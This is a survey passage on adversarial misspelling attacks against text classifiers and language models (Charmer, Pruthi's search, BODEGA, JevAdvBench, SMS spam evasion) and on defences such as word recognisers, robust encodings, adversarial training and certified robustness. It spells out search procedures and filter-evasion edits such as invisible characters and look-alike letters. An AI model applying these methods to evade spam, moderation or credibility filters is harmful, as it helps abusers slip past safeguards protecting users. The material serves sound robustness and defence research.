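Pruthi and colleagues instead limited the candidates to four kinds of typing error inside longer words, then tried each one until the label changed. If none changed it, they kept the edit that left the classifier least confident and tried every allowed edit on the remaining words. This search can miss a pair of edits that works only in combination.

They attacked four sentiment classifiers that read film reviews in different units. One is BERT, and the other three are small recurrent networks, which process a text one unit at a time. The table shows each classifier's accuracy when the attacker may use any of the four kinds of error. Its last two columns give the attack success rates calculated from these accuracies. All figures are percentages.

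| What the classifier reads | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits | Attack success, one edit | Attack success, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 | 26 | 49 |
| Words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 | 30 | 56 |
| Characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 | 54 | 80 |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 49 | 73 |

One edit per review was enough to make BERT do worse than random guessing at classifying sentiment. Its accuracy also fell when the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. On 200 sentence pairs, it dropped from 89% to 60% with one edit and 31% with two.

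BERT was by far the most accurate of the four on clean text, but the plain word model beat it by almost 13 points after one edit. This is surprising because a subword or character model can still use the remaining letters of a misspelled word, while a word model usually gets only its "unknown" token. Pruthi and colleagues explain that the "unknown" token also limits the attacker. For example, there are about 200 ways to insert a letter between the first and last letters of "beautiful". A word model maps nearly all of them to the same "unknown" token, so the attacker can in effect only remove the word. A character model receives about 200 different inputs, as does a subword model, since it splits different strings into different pieces, and the attacker needs only one of these inputs to work.

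The four kinds of error fit this explanation. "Beautiful" allows about 200 insertions, a few dozen replacements with a neighbouring key, seven deletions and six swaps of adjacent inner letters. BERT's accuracy after one edit was higher for the kinds of error that allow fewer edits, rising from 46.2% for insertions to 54.3% for neighbouring keys, 59.2% for deletions and 64.1% for swaps.

Ebrahimi and colleagues looked up which words their character network represented most similarly to a misspelled one. For "loral", a misspelling of "local", these included "moral" and "coral". For "pas!t", they were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor". The network may therefore treat a misspelling as a different word rather than a damaged version of the original, which helps to explain why some of these inputs do so much harm. With enough misspellings to choose from, an attacker has some control over which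 word that is.

None of this contradicts Tao and colleagues' finding that a character model kept more of its score than subword models when random characters were wrong. They measured the average effect of many random errors, while a search looks for the single worst one.

BERT is much larger than the other three networks and learned from far more text, so subwords alone can't explain its results. The three small networks are more alike, but the character model was the least accurate of them. Many of its correct answers were probably right by only a small margin, so a small edit could change them.

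### Charmer

In 2024 Abad Rocamora and colleagues published a search called Charmer, which needs only the classifier's scores and may edit any part of the text. For the example sentence with 100 characters and an alphabet of 60, it goes through these steps:

1. Probe all 201 positions. Charmer writes a test character, a space, into one position at a time and records the loss. Where there already is a space, it deletes the space instead. This takes 201 calls.
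2. Keep the 20 positions with the highest loss.
3. Try all 60 characters and the deletion at each of these positions, which takes 20 × 61 = 1,220 calls.
4. Keep the version with the highest loss. If the classifier now gives a wrong label, stop.
5. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the edited sentence. The limit is 10 edits, or 20 for the longer news items.

An edit therefore requires about 1,421 calls instead of 12,261. Unlike DeepWordBug and TextBugger, Charmer looks for the best position among characters rather than words, and it repeats the probing after every edit.

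Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose the number 20 based on an experiment with BERT and a single edit, in which they varied the number of positions from 1 to 70. More positions always led to more successful attacks, but the gains were small beyond 20. Choosing the positions at random worked much worse than probing. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only the single best position, which reduces the number of calls per edit in the example to 201 + 61 = 262. The attack on Llama 2-Chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, was even faster because it first masked each token to find the most important one and then probed only the positions inside it.

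The next table compares the methods on SST-2, with the average edit distance under "edits".

| Method | Success against BERT (%) | Edits | Seconds per review | Success against Llama 2-Chat 7B (%) | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.4 | 3.74 | 0.22 | 50.8 | 5.24 |
| TextBugger | 68.5 | 5.97 | 1.75 | 41.9 | 8.99 |
| Trying every plausible typing error | 90.9 | 2.22 | 4.86 | not tested | not tested |
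| Charmer-Fast | 100 | 1.74 | 0.34 | 95.5 | 2.55 |
| Charmer | 100 | 1.47 | 1.27 | not tested | not tested |

Charmer fooled BERT on every review the model had classified correctly, usually with one or two edits. Llama 2 was only slightly harder to fool, though the difference between the two models looked far bigger with older methods. Llama 2 withstood most TextBugger attacks, but Charmer could change nearly all of its correct answers, so testing with TextBugger alone would have greatly overstated its robustness.

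The gap between the methods isn't all due to better searching. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the older methods with their default settings, which include their own limits on what a method may change. Charmer has more freedom, so they also ran it against BERT with limits much like those of Pruthi and colleagues. It could also edit each word only once and change only lower-case English letters. Charmer still succeeded on 96.7% of the reviews and needed 1.86 edits on average. Most of its success therefore doesn't depend on unusual edits. (Limits of this kind matter much more when the classifier has a spelling corrector in front of it.)

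Results on other tasks were similar. Against BERT, Charmer succeeded on 98.5% of news items with an average of 3.68 edits, and on every example from MNLI, a large NLI collection, with an average of 1.14 edits. RoBERTa was no more robust overall, as Charmer's success rates against it ranged from 96.9% to 100% across five tasks.

The MNLI result is striking because NLI held up best against random typing errors in the tests of Zhao and colleagues. Those tests used newer and larger models, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they are easy to reconcile, because Charmer edited only the hypothesis, which is often a short sentence in which one word determines the label, and a random error will usually miss that word.

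Some of Charmer's successes may not be real errors, since the algorithm can turn "not" into "now" and so change the correct label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used an embedding model to measure the similarity between the original and edited texts, which averaged 0.90 on SST-2 and 0.85 on MNLI. This is a weak safeguard because very similar sentences can have opposite labels. Pruthi and colleagues instead asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews. Their judgments matched the original labels for 48 of 50 edited reviews that had fooled the classifier, and for 49 of 50 unedited reviews. This suggests that such edits very rarely change the correct label, at least for sentiment and when the edits are inside longer words.

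### Newer and larger models

Llama 2 came out in 2023 and is several generations old. Newer models are much more capable, so one might expect them to be harder to fool.

That didn't hold for classifiers that judge whether a text is credible, which platforms use to filter false or manipulative posts. People whose posts are filtered out have a motive to evade the classifier, and they can reword a post and try again. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces BODEGA, a test based on this situation. It covers four tasks, recognising hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours, with about 400 texts to attack in each. The attacks replace characters or words, and the score depends on both whether the label changed and how similar the new text is to the original.

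A small recurrent network classified a sentence as propaganda with 95% confidence. After an attack replaced "Despite" with "Given" at the start of the sentence, the network classified it as not propaganda by a narrow margin. The attack took 26 attempts to find this replacement.

Large language models were often easier to fool than smaller, older classifiers. Attacks on Google's Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. This figure is the largest difference, and it covers word replacements as well as character edits, so we can't use it to determine how much more vulnerable Gemma is to misspellings. It is still good evidence that larger models aren't automatically more robust.

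Some recent models fail under attacks that do little searching. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) inserted diacritics into Arabic tweets. Diacritics are small vowel marks that most everyday Arabic text leaves out. Without first looking for important characters, the attack reduced the accuracy of the sentiment classifier AraBERT from 94% to 2%. CaMeLBERT's accuracy fell from 95% to 15%, while MARBERT's fell only from 99% to 94%.

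These results are weaker evidence about newer models than they seem, because all five classifiers in the study belong to the BERT family or are close relatives. The edits were also extensive, amounting to about 15% of the text for AraBERT. The tweets used for training contained no diacritics, so the classifiers had not seen these symbols in the task, and a program could delete the marks before classification. The opposite results for AraBERT and MARBERT are more informative. A similar attack with look-alike letters reduced AraBERT's accuracy to 0% and MARBERT's to 86%, and Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT benefited from its pretraining on messy, mixed-script tweets.

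### A current decision model

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on current systems. Its main target was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Given a question about a text, Jev returns a probability, one of several given options or a level on a scale, but never free text. In practice, it is a classifier whose labels the user can choose for each question. The benchmark has 862 questions, on topics such as customer support and content moderation, and twelve kinds of attack. Hu and colleagues attacked only questions that Jev answered correctly, and counted an attack as successful only if at least two of three repeated calls gave a wrong answer.

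Character edits turned 24.1% of Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones. Repeating the same request without any edit produced a wrong answer in only 0.17% of calls, so this is far more than noise. The paper's conclusion that classic small edits barely affect Jev's decisions is true of most of the edits tested, but not of character edits. Reordering the options turned 2.4% of correct decisions into wrong ones, paraphrasing a sentence 8.0%, and replacing words with synonyms 9.1%. The effect of character edits is small only compared with the strongest attacks in the benchmark, such as inserting a plausible but faulty argument for a wrong answer, which succeeded 77.2% of the time.

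Finding a successful character edit took a median of 578 calls, far more than the 24 for a faulty argument but less than half the number Charmer needs for a single edit in the 100-character example.

Services that use Jev often act on an answer automatically only if the model's confidence is high, but this precaution also failed against some character edits. With a threshold of 0.8, 72.7% of the answers still passed after character edits, and 10% of those were wrong. So about 7% of the attacked requests would have led to a wrong automatic action, and a person would have had to check another 27%.

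Hu and colleagues' search was almost certainly weaker than Charmer, although they did not run Charmer, so there is no direct comparison. Their search ranks the words and then looks for the best character edits in the highest-ranked word that it may change, which makes it more like DeepWordBug and TextBugger. It also had to stop after 1,024 calls. Charmer would use more than that on the first edit of a 100-character text, and for a 500-character text the probing alone would take 1,001 calls. Against Llama 2, the methods that rank words succeeded about half as often as Charmer-Fast. If the same were true of Jev, a stronger search would find adversarial examples for many more of its decisions. Jev returns probabilities, so the only obstacle to running Charmer on it is the cost of the calls.

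The 24.1% success rate may also be an underestimate because language models reviewed all the edited texts and removed those whose correct answer seemed to have changed. Before this review, the success rate of character edits was 41.2%. Some of the removals were surely right, and the 100% that Charmer achieved against BERT might shrink under a similar review. But the reviewers examined an edited text a second time, under stricter rules, only if it had fooled a model, so successful edits were more likely to be removed than unsuccessful ones. The review also wasn't very reliable. Its stages agreed with labels from another language model in only 65% to 75% of the cases that Hu and colleagues checked. The true success rate for this search is probably between 24% and 41%.

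Hu and colleagues also sent the edited texts to eight open models of the same kind, where the character edits changed between 6.7% and 12.7% of correct decisions. The search had chosen the edits for their effect on Jev, and adversarial examples for one model often fail on another, so these results don't show that the eight models are more robust than Jev. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found that Charmer's edits were less effective when transferred between models. A fair comparison would need a separate search against each model.

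## Spelling correction, robust encodings and adversarial training

A developer can protect a classifier from misspellings by cleaning up the text before the classifier reads it, or by training the classifier on misspelled text. Cleaning up the text can work very well if the attacker makes only certain kinds of typing error, but it gives almost no protection once the attacker can make other edits too. Training protects less completely and lowers accuracy somewhat, but it depends less on which characters the attacker uses.

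### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues put a separate word recognition model in front of the classifier. The recogniser predicts the intended word at each position in the sentence, and the classifier reads only the predicted words. Training the recogniser takes no hand-labelled data, since a program can misspell ordinary sentences and use the original words as the correct answers. One recogniser can also protect several classifiers.

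For each word, the recogniser receives the first letter, the last letter and an unordered bag of the letters in between. This design follows studies of human reading in which people understood words with jumbled inner letters. "Beautiful" becomes b, l and a bag with a, e, f, i, t and two u's. "Beuatiful" produces the same input, so the swap has no effect. Dropping, adding or replacing an inner letter changes the bag, and a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions then has to infer the word from the remaining letters and the words around it.

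The recogniser can output only 10,000 words, and about one word in twenty in the test reviews never occurred in its training reviews. When it answers "unknown", the system needs a fallback. Pruthi and colleagues tried three:

- *Pass-through* gives the classifier the word as written, including any misspelling.
- *Neutral word* replaces the word with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
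- *Background* asks a second recogniser, which knows about 78,000 words from a larger collection of film reviews.

The recogniser got 6.9% of words wrong with the background fallback, compared with 10.2% with pass-through and 10.6% with the neutral word. But the neutral word protected both classifiers better. When the attacker could choose one edit, BERT's accuracy on film reviews rose from 45.8% without a recogniser to 73.0% with the background fallback and 75.0% with the neutral word. A small classifier that reads whole words gained only one point from the background fallback (from 58.6% to 59.6%) and almost five from the neutral word.

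### Counting the attacker's options

Part of a recogniser's protection comes from leaving the attacker fewer different inputs to choose from. Pruthi and colleagues measure this choice with a quantity they call sensitivity:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right].$$

Here $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ are the $n$ misspelled versions of a sentence $s$, $W$ is the recogniser, $V$ converts its output into the units that the classifier reads, and $\#_u$ counts the distinct results. To estimate the average, Pruthi and colleagues picked one word at random in each sentence and misspelled it in every allowed way.

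For inserted letters and a classifier such as BERT, sensitivity was 19.2% with pass-through, 1.3% with the background fallback and 0.8% with the neutral word. If a word allows 200 insertions, these rates correspond to about 38, 3 and 2 different inputs. The next table gives percentages for all four kinds of typing error together and includes After the Deadline, an open-source spelling checker.

| Protection for BERT | Words wrong | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
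|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | not measured | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, background | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

A recogniser can easily achieve low sensitivity by discarding meaning. One that turned every word into "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity but would be useless. The neutral word also discards some meaning. When BERT judged whether two sentences mean the same thing, the neutral word lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 84% because it replaced some correctly spelled names. Pass-through kept clean accuracy at 89% and was also slightly more accurate after one edit, at 84.5% compared with 82.5%.

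### One code for words that share a misspelling

A recogniser has to decide which word the writer meant, but some misspellings are ambiguous. "Aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) avoid this decision by giving "at" and "aunt" the same code. The classifier reads codes instead of words, so it doesn't matter which word "aut" stands for.

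Such links form chains. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet", while "abet" and "about" can both become "abot". If all linked words share a code, "at" and "about" end up with the same one, although no single misspelling connects them. Jones and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability (all versions of a word get the same code) and fidelity (different words keep different codes). Their better system gives "at" and "about" separate codes, but some misspellings of the rare word "abet" then get a different code from others.

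To find a good compromise, they score each way of grouping the words:

$$\Phi = \gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}, \qquad \text{Stab} = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B(w_i)|.$$

Here $\rho(w_i)$ is the frequency of a word and $|B(w_i)|$ is the number of different codes its misspellings can get. Fid falls when several frequent words share a code. The weight $\gamma$ was 0.3, the value that worked best on film reviews. The procedure starts with 100,000 common words in separate groups, repeatedly merges the two groups whose union raises the score most, and stops when no merger raises it. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. In practice, each group's code is its most frequent word, so BERT can still use what it learned about English.

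Few codes also make a complete check possible. Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one typing error in *every* word, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. "The movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 versions, and a film review has about $10^{97}$ on average. Nobody can run a classifier on that many texts, but the number of different encodings is only

$$|B(w_1)| \times |B(w_2)| \times \dots \times |B(w_L)|$$

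for a text of $L$ words. If three words have two possible codes each and all others have one, there are eight encodings to try. For 66% of the film reviews, all versions had the same encoding. The share was 25% in RTE, a small NLI collection, but even there most examples had fewer than nine encodings.

If the classifier is right on every encoding, it is right on every allowed misspelling of the text. Checking every encoding therefore gives the exact robust accuracy. Certificates for general edit distance need other methods. The table shows averages over six tasks, in percent. For the first three systems, only a limited search was feasible, so their robust accuracy figures are upper bounds.

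| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a limited search | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | unknown |
| BERT trained with random typing errors | 83.1 | 12.2 | unknown |
| BERT with a word recogniser (neutral word) | 78.2 | 35.3 | unknown |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

Robust encodings thus lowered accuracy by ten points on clean text, and the worst possible misspellings lowered it by only about five more. The drop on clean text depended on the task. It was four points on one set of paraphrase pairs and more than 15 on the NLI collection MNLI, where accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. One word often decides an NLI label, so merging words probably does more harm there.

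### Edits the designers ruled out

Word recognisers and robust encodings both assume an attacker who follows rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to test what happens when those rules are lifted. They used the same five rules as in their test on unprotected BERT: the attacker may not edit a word's first letter, its last letter or any word shorter than four characters, may not edit the same word twice, and may use only lower-case English letters. They first applied all five, then lifted one at a time, and finally dropped all of them. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

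| Rules for the attacker | BERT with a word recogniser | BERT with robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| Short words allowed | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| Repeated edits to a word allowed | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| Last letters allowed | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| First letters allowed | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Other characters allowed | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

The 0.96% in the first row confirms that robust encodings work as Jones and colleagues claim under their own rules. Their exact figures for film reviews, 83.1% clean and 80.7% robust, imply that about 3% of the correct answers were vulnerable, and Charmer found some such cases. But lifting a single rule removed nearly all of the protection.

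The most damaging change was to allow characters other than lower-case letters, probably because of how the codes handle them. A word with a digit or a full stop in the middle isn't an expected misspelling of any word, so it gets the code for unknown strings, which BERT receives as a placeholder for a missing word. An attacker can therefore erase almost any word in the review with one edit.

Jones and colleagues' method could in principle cover more kinds of edit, but only by merging more words. If the first letter may change, then "cat", "hat" and "bat" are all misspellings of one another and have to share a code for full stability. Fidelity, already low, would drop further.

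The word recogniser did badly even when the attacker followed all five rules. Pruthi and colleagues had tested it with one or two edits, whereas Charmer could make up to ten, although it needed only 2.08 on average. Without the rules, the recogniser seems to have made BERT easier to fool. Charmer succeeded on every review, with an average edit distance of 1.28. Since every successful attack has a distance of at least one, a single edit must have been enough for at least 72% of the reviews, compared with 64% for BERT without a recogniser.

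These rules also describe real attackers poorly. For example, Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that people who want to evade a filter do add and delete spaces. The rules make sense for accidental typing errors, and a word recogniser may still be useful against those.

### Training on the most damaging edits

In adversarial training, a search attacks the classifier while it is still learning, and the classifier learns from the edited texts. In its basic form, the training minimises the worst loss that the search can find:

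$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(S,y)}\left[\max_{S' \in \mathcal{S}_k(S)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(S'), y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and the inner maximum is the attacker's search problem.

The first attempts at adversarial training with misspellings failed. Pruthi and colleagues kept training BERT on edits that had fooled it until the results stopped improving. This raised accuracy after one edit chosen to fool the model from 45.8% to only 47.0%. Adding random typing errors to the training data lowered it to 41.0%. BERT learned the misspelled training texts well but was still easy to fool with misspellings of words it hadn't seen in training.

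Abad Rocamora and colleagues had much more success in 2024 with Charmer. They trained five copies of BERT on film reviews, with one edit per text and a loss that also penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean and the edited text. They trained other copies on word substitutions found by the TextGrad method. The last column of the table shows the success rate of TextFooler, another attack that replaces whole words. All figures are percentages.

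| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success, one character edit | Attack success, word substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 |
| With Charmer's edits | 87.20 | 20.34 | 95.17 |
| With word substitutions | 80.94 | 67.34 | 71.36 |

Training on Charmer's character edits raised accuracy under a one-edit attack from about 33% to 69%. It gave no protection against word substitutions, and training on word substitutions gave none against character edits. The classifier evidently learned to tolerate only the kind of change it was trained on.

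The different loss and the larger training set, which includes short phrases as well as full sentences, probably contributed to this success. One reason for caution is that the test used the same search and one-edit limit as the training.

Training with Charmer's edits raises accuracy by 36 points on attacked texts and lowers it by five on clean ones. If every error is equally bad, the training reduces total errors only if more than about one text in eight comes from an attacker. That share is plausible for a spam filter but not for a program that sorts customer comments.

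### Making the search cheaper

Charmer tries more than a thousand versions of a text per edit, which is slow when every training example needs its own search. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a smaller search called LEAF, which tries 100 versions of any text, regardless of length. LEAF puts a space at each of 50 random positions in turn and keeps the most damaging position, then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one.

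They used LEAF on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. The training needs no labels. It only asks the new text encoder $f_\theta$ to give an edited caption almost the same vector as the original encoder gave the clean one:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{S'_i} \big\| f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i) - f_\theta(S'_i) \big\|^2.$$

For a batch of 128 captions, LEAF took 3.2 seconds, Charmer 118 seconds and Charmer-Fast 15 seconds. The resulting models were almost equally robust, correctly classifying 59.8%, 60.2% and 60.2% of news items, respectively, after one edit chosen by the full Charmer search.

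In a larger CLIP model, LEAF raised accuracy under this attack from 44.5% to 63.2%, while accuracy on clean news items fell by less than one percentage point. Accuracy also improved under attacks with up to five edits, although training used only one. The small loss on clean text is encouraging, but it may not hold for tasks harder than sorting news by topic.

LEAF also excludes edits that create a new English word. Without this rule, the model learned to treat some captions with different meanings alike, and its accuracy at recognising ordinary images fell from 74.7% to 65.5%.

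### Random noise in training

Training on random edits, without any search, is simpler still. In an experiment with CLIP, random edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, about half the 18.7 points gained with searched edits. But Pruthi and colleagues found that random errors made things worse with BERT, so random edits can't be relied on to help.

Training on random noise protects more reliably against random noise in use. Besides the Qwen classifiers that held up better on noisy film reviews, Tao and colleagues trained two BERT embedding models. These differed only in whether half of the sentence pairs contained character noise. With 10% of characters replaced, the noise-trained model kept 59% of its clean score and the other kept 52%. Training on character noise helped only against character noise, but training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard errors helped just as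 much against character noise and preserved robustness to missing words.

The effect on large language models was bigger. Tao and colleagues measured how far 10% character noise shifted next-token probabilities, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Noisy training reduced the average shift from 0.30 to 0.17. It also made a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 13 points more accurate on news topics when 30% of characters were wrong, with no loss on clean text. None of these tests involved a search for the most damaging edit, so the gains against a determined attacker could be much smaller.

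### Kinds of edit missing from the training

Spammers can switch to edits that the developer didn't think of. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested this with text messages. Their edits change at most one character in each common spam word, insert invisible characters, or replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". They sent messages between real phones to confirm that invisible characters and look-alike letters survive delivery.

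Spam filters in current use were easy to evade. Mezo, the best of three phone apps in the study, caught 89.6% of the unedited spam messages, but 47.3% when spaces were added and 41.2% when letters were replaced with look-alikes.

Salman and colleagues then trained three versions of a BERT spam filter. They trained the first only on clean messages, the second also on spam with inserted letters and invisible characters, and the third on spam with every kind of edit. These selected results show the percentage of spam each version caught.

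| Edit to the spam message | Clean training | Two kinds of edit in training | All kinds in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Inserted letters | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Invisible characters | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Spaces | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Deleted letters | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers almost fully to similar edits but poorly to look-alike letters, where training on two kinds of edit falls 19.8 points short of full training. A filter that misses a fifth of such messages is weak. But the comparison overstates the transfer to similar edits, because the filter with clean training already caught 94% to 97% of those messages. Training that didn't include look-alike letters improved detection of them by 38 points, by far the largest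 gain.

The filter may have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of spam rather than to read misspelled words, because all the edited messages in the training data were spam. The version trained on all kinds of edit caught 99.7% of spam with inserted letters but only 97.9% of unedited spam, which fits this explanation. The results in the table come only from spam, so they don't show how often such a filter would block a legitimate message with a typing error. That version's false alarm rate on unedited legitimate messages rose from 0.30% to 0.82%.

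Salman and colleagues also generated the edits once and reused them to test the retrained filters, whereas a spammer could search for new edits that fool the retrained filter.

To close the remaining gap, they combined the second version with two smaller classifiers and treated a message as spam if any of the three did. The combination caught about 90% of the spam with look-alike letters, but it also blocks every legitimate message that any of the three blocks. One of the smaller classifiers alone blocks 2.9% of legitimate messages, almost ten times as many as BERT with clean training.

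## Proving that no small edit changes the label

A failed attack does not prove that no small edit changes the label, because the attack may have skipped one that does. Even Charmer tries only about one in nine of the strings that are one edit away from a 100-character text.

A certificate rules this out for one text. It is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance changes the predicted label. If $y$ is the label that the classifier $f$ predicts for the text $S$, the proof has to establish that

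$$f(S')_y > \max_{\hat y \neq y} f(S')_{\hat y} \quad \text{for every } S' \text{ with } d(S, S') \le k.$$

The proof must show that the predicted label keeps the highest score on every string within distance $k$ of the text. The largest $k$ for which the proof succeeds is the text's certified radius. Verified accuracy at distance $k$ is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least $k$. A proof can fail on a text that is robust, so verified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

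### Trying every string

The most direct proof is to run the classifier on every string within the allowed edit distance. Jones and colleagues could do something similar because their encodings left only a few different inputs to check, but general edit distance leaves far more. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) tried the full check on small character-level networks in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. An AG News item had up to 85,686 strings at distance 1, and one of the networks took an average of 29 seconds per item to classify them all.

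That network's exact robust accuracy was 62.07%, and its accuracy under Charmer's attack was 62.20%, so Charmer missed only about one vulnerable text in 800. For this network, a failed one-edit attack by Charmer is therefore very good evidence of robustness, but establishing that required the full check. At distance 2, the longest texts have billions of variants, and the full check ran out of time.

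### Voting on texts with missing words

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, avoid the full check by adding randomness to the classifier. Their method extends *RS-Del* (2023), which largely the same team had developed for detecting malware, to ordinary texts and more than two labels. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word of the text at random with a fixed probability, such as 90%, and keep the remaining words in order.
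2. Let an ordinary classifier label what is left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and predict the label with the most votes.
4. Use 4,000 random copies to estimate the vote shares, and calculate the certified radius from them.

The ordinary classifier in their experiments is RoBERTa, fine-tuned on texts with deleted words so that it learns to cope with them.

The proof is short. Suppose an attacker replaces one word. In 90% of the random copies, the deletion removes that word, and the classifier receives exactly what it would have received from the original text. The attacker can influence only the other 10%. After $r$ replacements, a copy is free of the attacker's words with probability $p^r$, where $p$ is the deletion probability. The winning label's vote share can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$, and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their shares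 on the original text, the label is safe as long as $\mu_1 - \mu_2 > 2(1-p^r)$. Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p}\left(1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

For example, suppose the deletion probability is 0.9 and the vote is 95% to 5%. The formula gives $\log_{0.9} 0.55 \approx 5.7$, so the radius is 5. Since $0.9^5$ is about 0.59, five replacements can shift each share by at most 41 points, which leaves the winner with at least 54% and the runner-up with at most 46%. A sixth replacement could shift each share by 47 points, enough to reverse the result.

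The formula covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements, because replacements are the worst case for the proof. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) relies on the same fact in looking for certificates that take less computation. The radius in the example would be 6 against an attacker who can only insert or delete words.

Computing the vote shares exactly is infeasible because a text of 200 words has $2^{200}$ possible sets of deletions. Huang and colleagues therefore use a low estimate of the winning label's share and a high estimate of the runner-up's. They choose these estimates so that the certificate holds with 95% confidence, which means that the calculated radius for each text has up to a 5% chance of being too large. The certificate applies only to the voting procedure, so the same RoBERTa model has no guarantee when used without the deletions and the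 vote.

### How far the certificates reach

The deletion probability sets the maximum certified radius. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most 3 edits with 80% deletion, 6 with 90% and 13 with 95%. More deletion also leaves the classifier with less text. Each cell in this table, based on results from Huang and colleagues, shows the accuracy on unedited texts in percent, then the median certified radius in words.

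| Texts | Average words | Ordinary RoBERTa | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 38 | 94.8 | 93.3 / 2 | 91.7 / 3 | 87.8 / 3 | 25.1 / 0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.5 | 89.6 / 1 | 88.3 / 2 | 85.6 / 3 | 68.0 / 6 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0 | 97.8 / 3 | 97.8 / 6 | 97.8 / 10 | 84.2 / 25 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2 | 98.9 / 3 | 98.3 / 6 | 96.1 / 10 | 86.9 / 19 |
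| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2 | 95.6 / 2 | 93.2 / 5 | 92.1 / 8 | 85.8 / 16 |

With 90% deletion, only about four words of a typical news item remain in each copy, yet the vote on the topic is correct almost 92% of the time. At 99%, about two thirds of the copies of such an item have no words left, and accuracy drops to chance. Spam is much easier to recognise from fragments. At 80% and 90% deletion, the median radius for spam is the highest possible, which means the votes on most emails were nearly unanimous. Film reviews have much smaller radii even though they are just as long, probably because a few words often decide the sentiment.

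The best deletion rate depends on the text, so *AdaptDel* (2025) replaces the fixed rate with one that adapts to each text. It still certifies robustness under general edit distance.

An attacker doesn't have to stay within the certified radius. Huang and colleagues also attacked the classifiers with DeepWordBug's misspellings. Under this attack, voting with 90% deletion raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 30.0% to 49.9% on film reviews and from 80.2% to 94.3% on spam. These accuracies are upper bounds, because DeepWordBug is a fairly weak search and Huang and colleagues counted attacks that took more than ten minutes as failures.

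Certificates for texts existed before CERT-ED, but they covered fewer kinds of edit. RanMASK, the main method Huang and colleagues compare against, replaces words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them. This keeps the length of the text fixed, so the certificate covers only replacements and no longer applies if a single word is inserted. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) derived separate guarantees for synonyms, reordered words, insertions and deletions. But Huang and colleagues calculate that, for general edit distance, its certified radius is zero for any text longer than two words. Readers therefore need to know which combinations of edits a method covers, even if it certifies both insertions and deletions.

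### From words to characters

The radii in the table count words, which Huang and colleagues separate at spaces. Their formula works for any unit, so it can certify character edits directly if the procedure deletes single characters. Deleting characters makes the classifier's task much harder, because ten scattered letters from a 100-character sentence reveal very little, while four whole words from a news item can reveal its topic.

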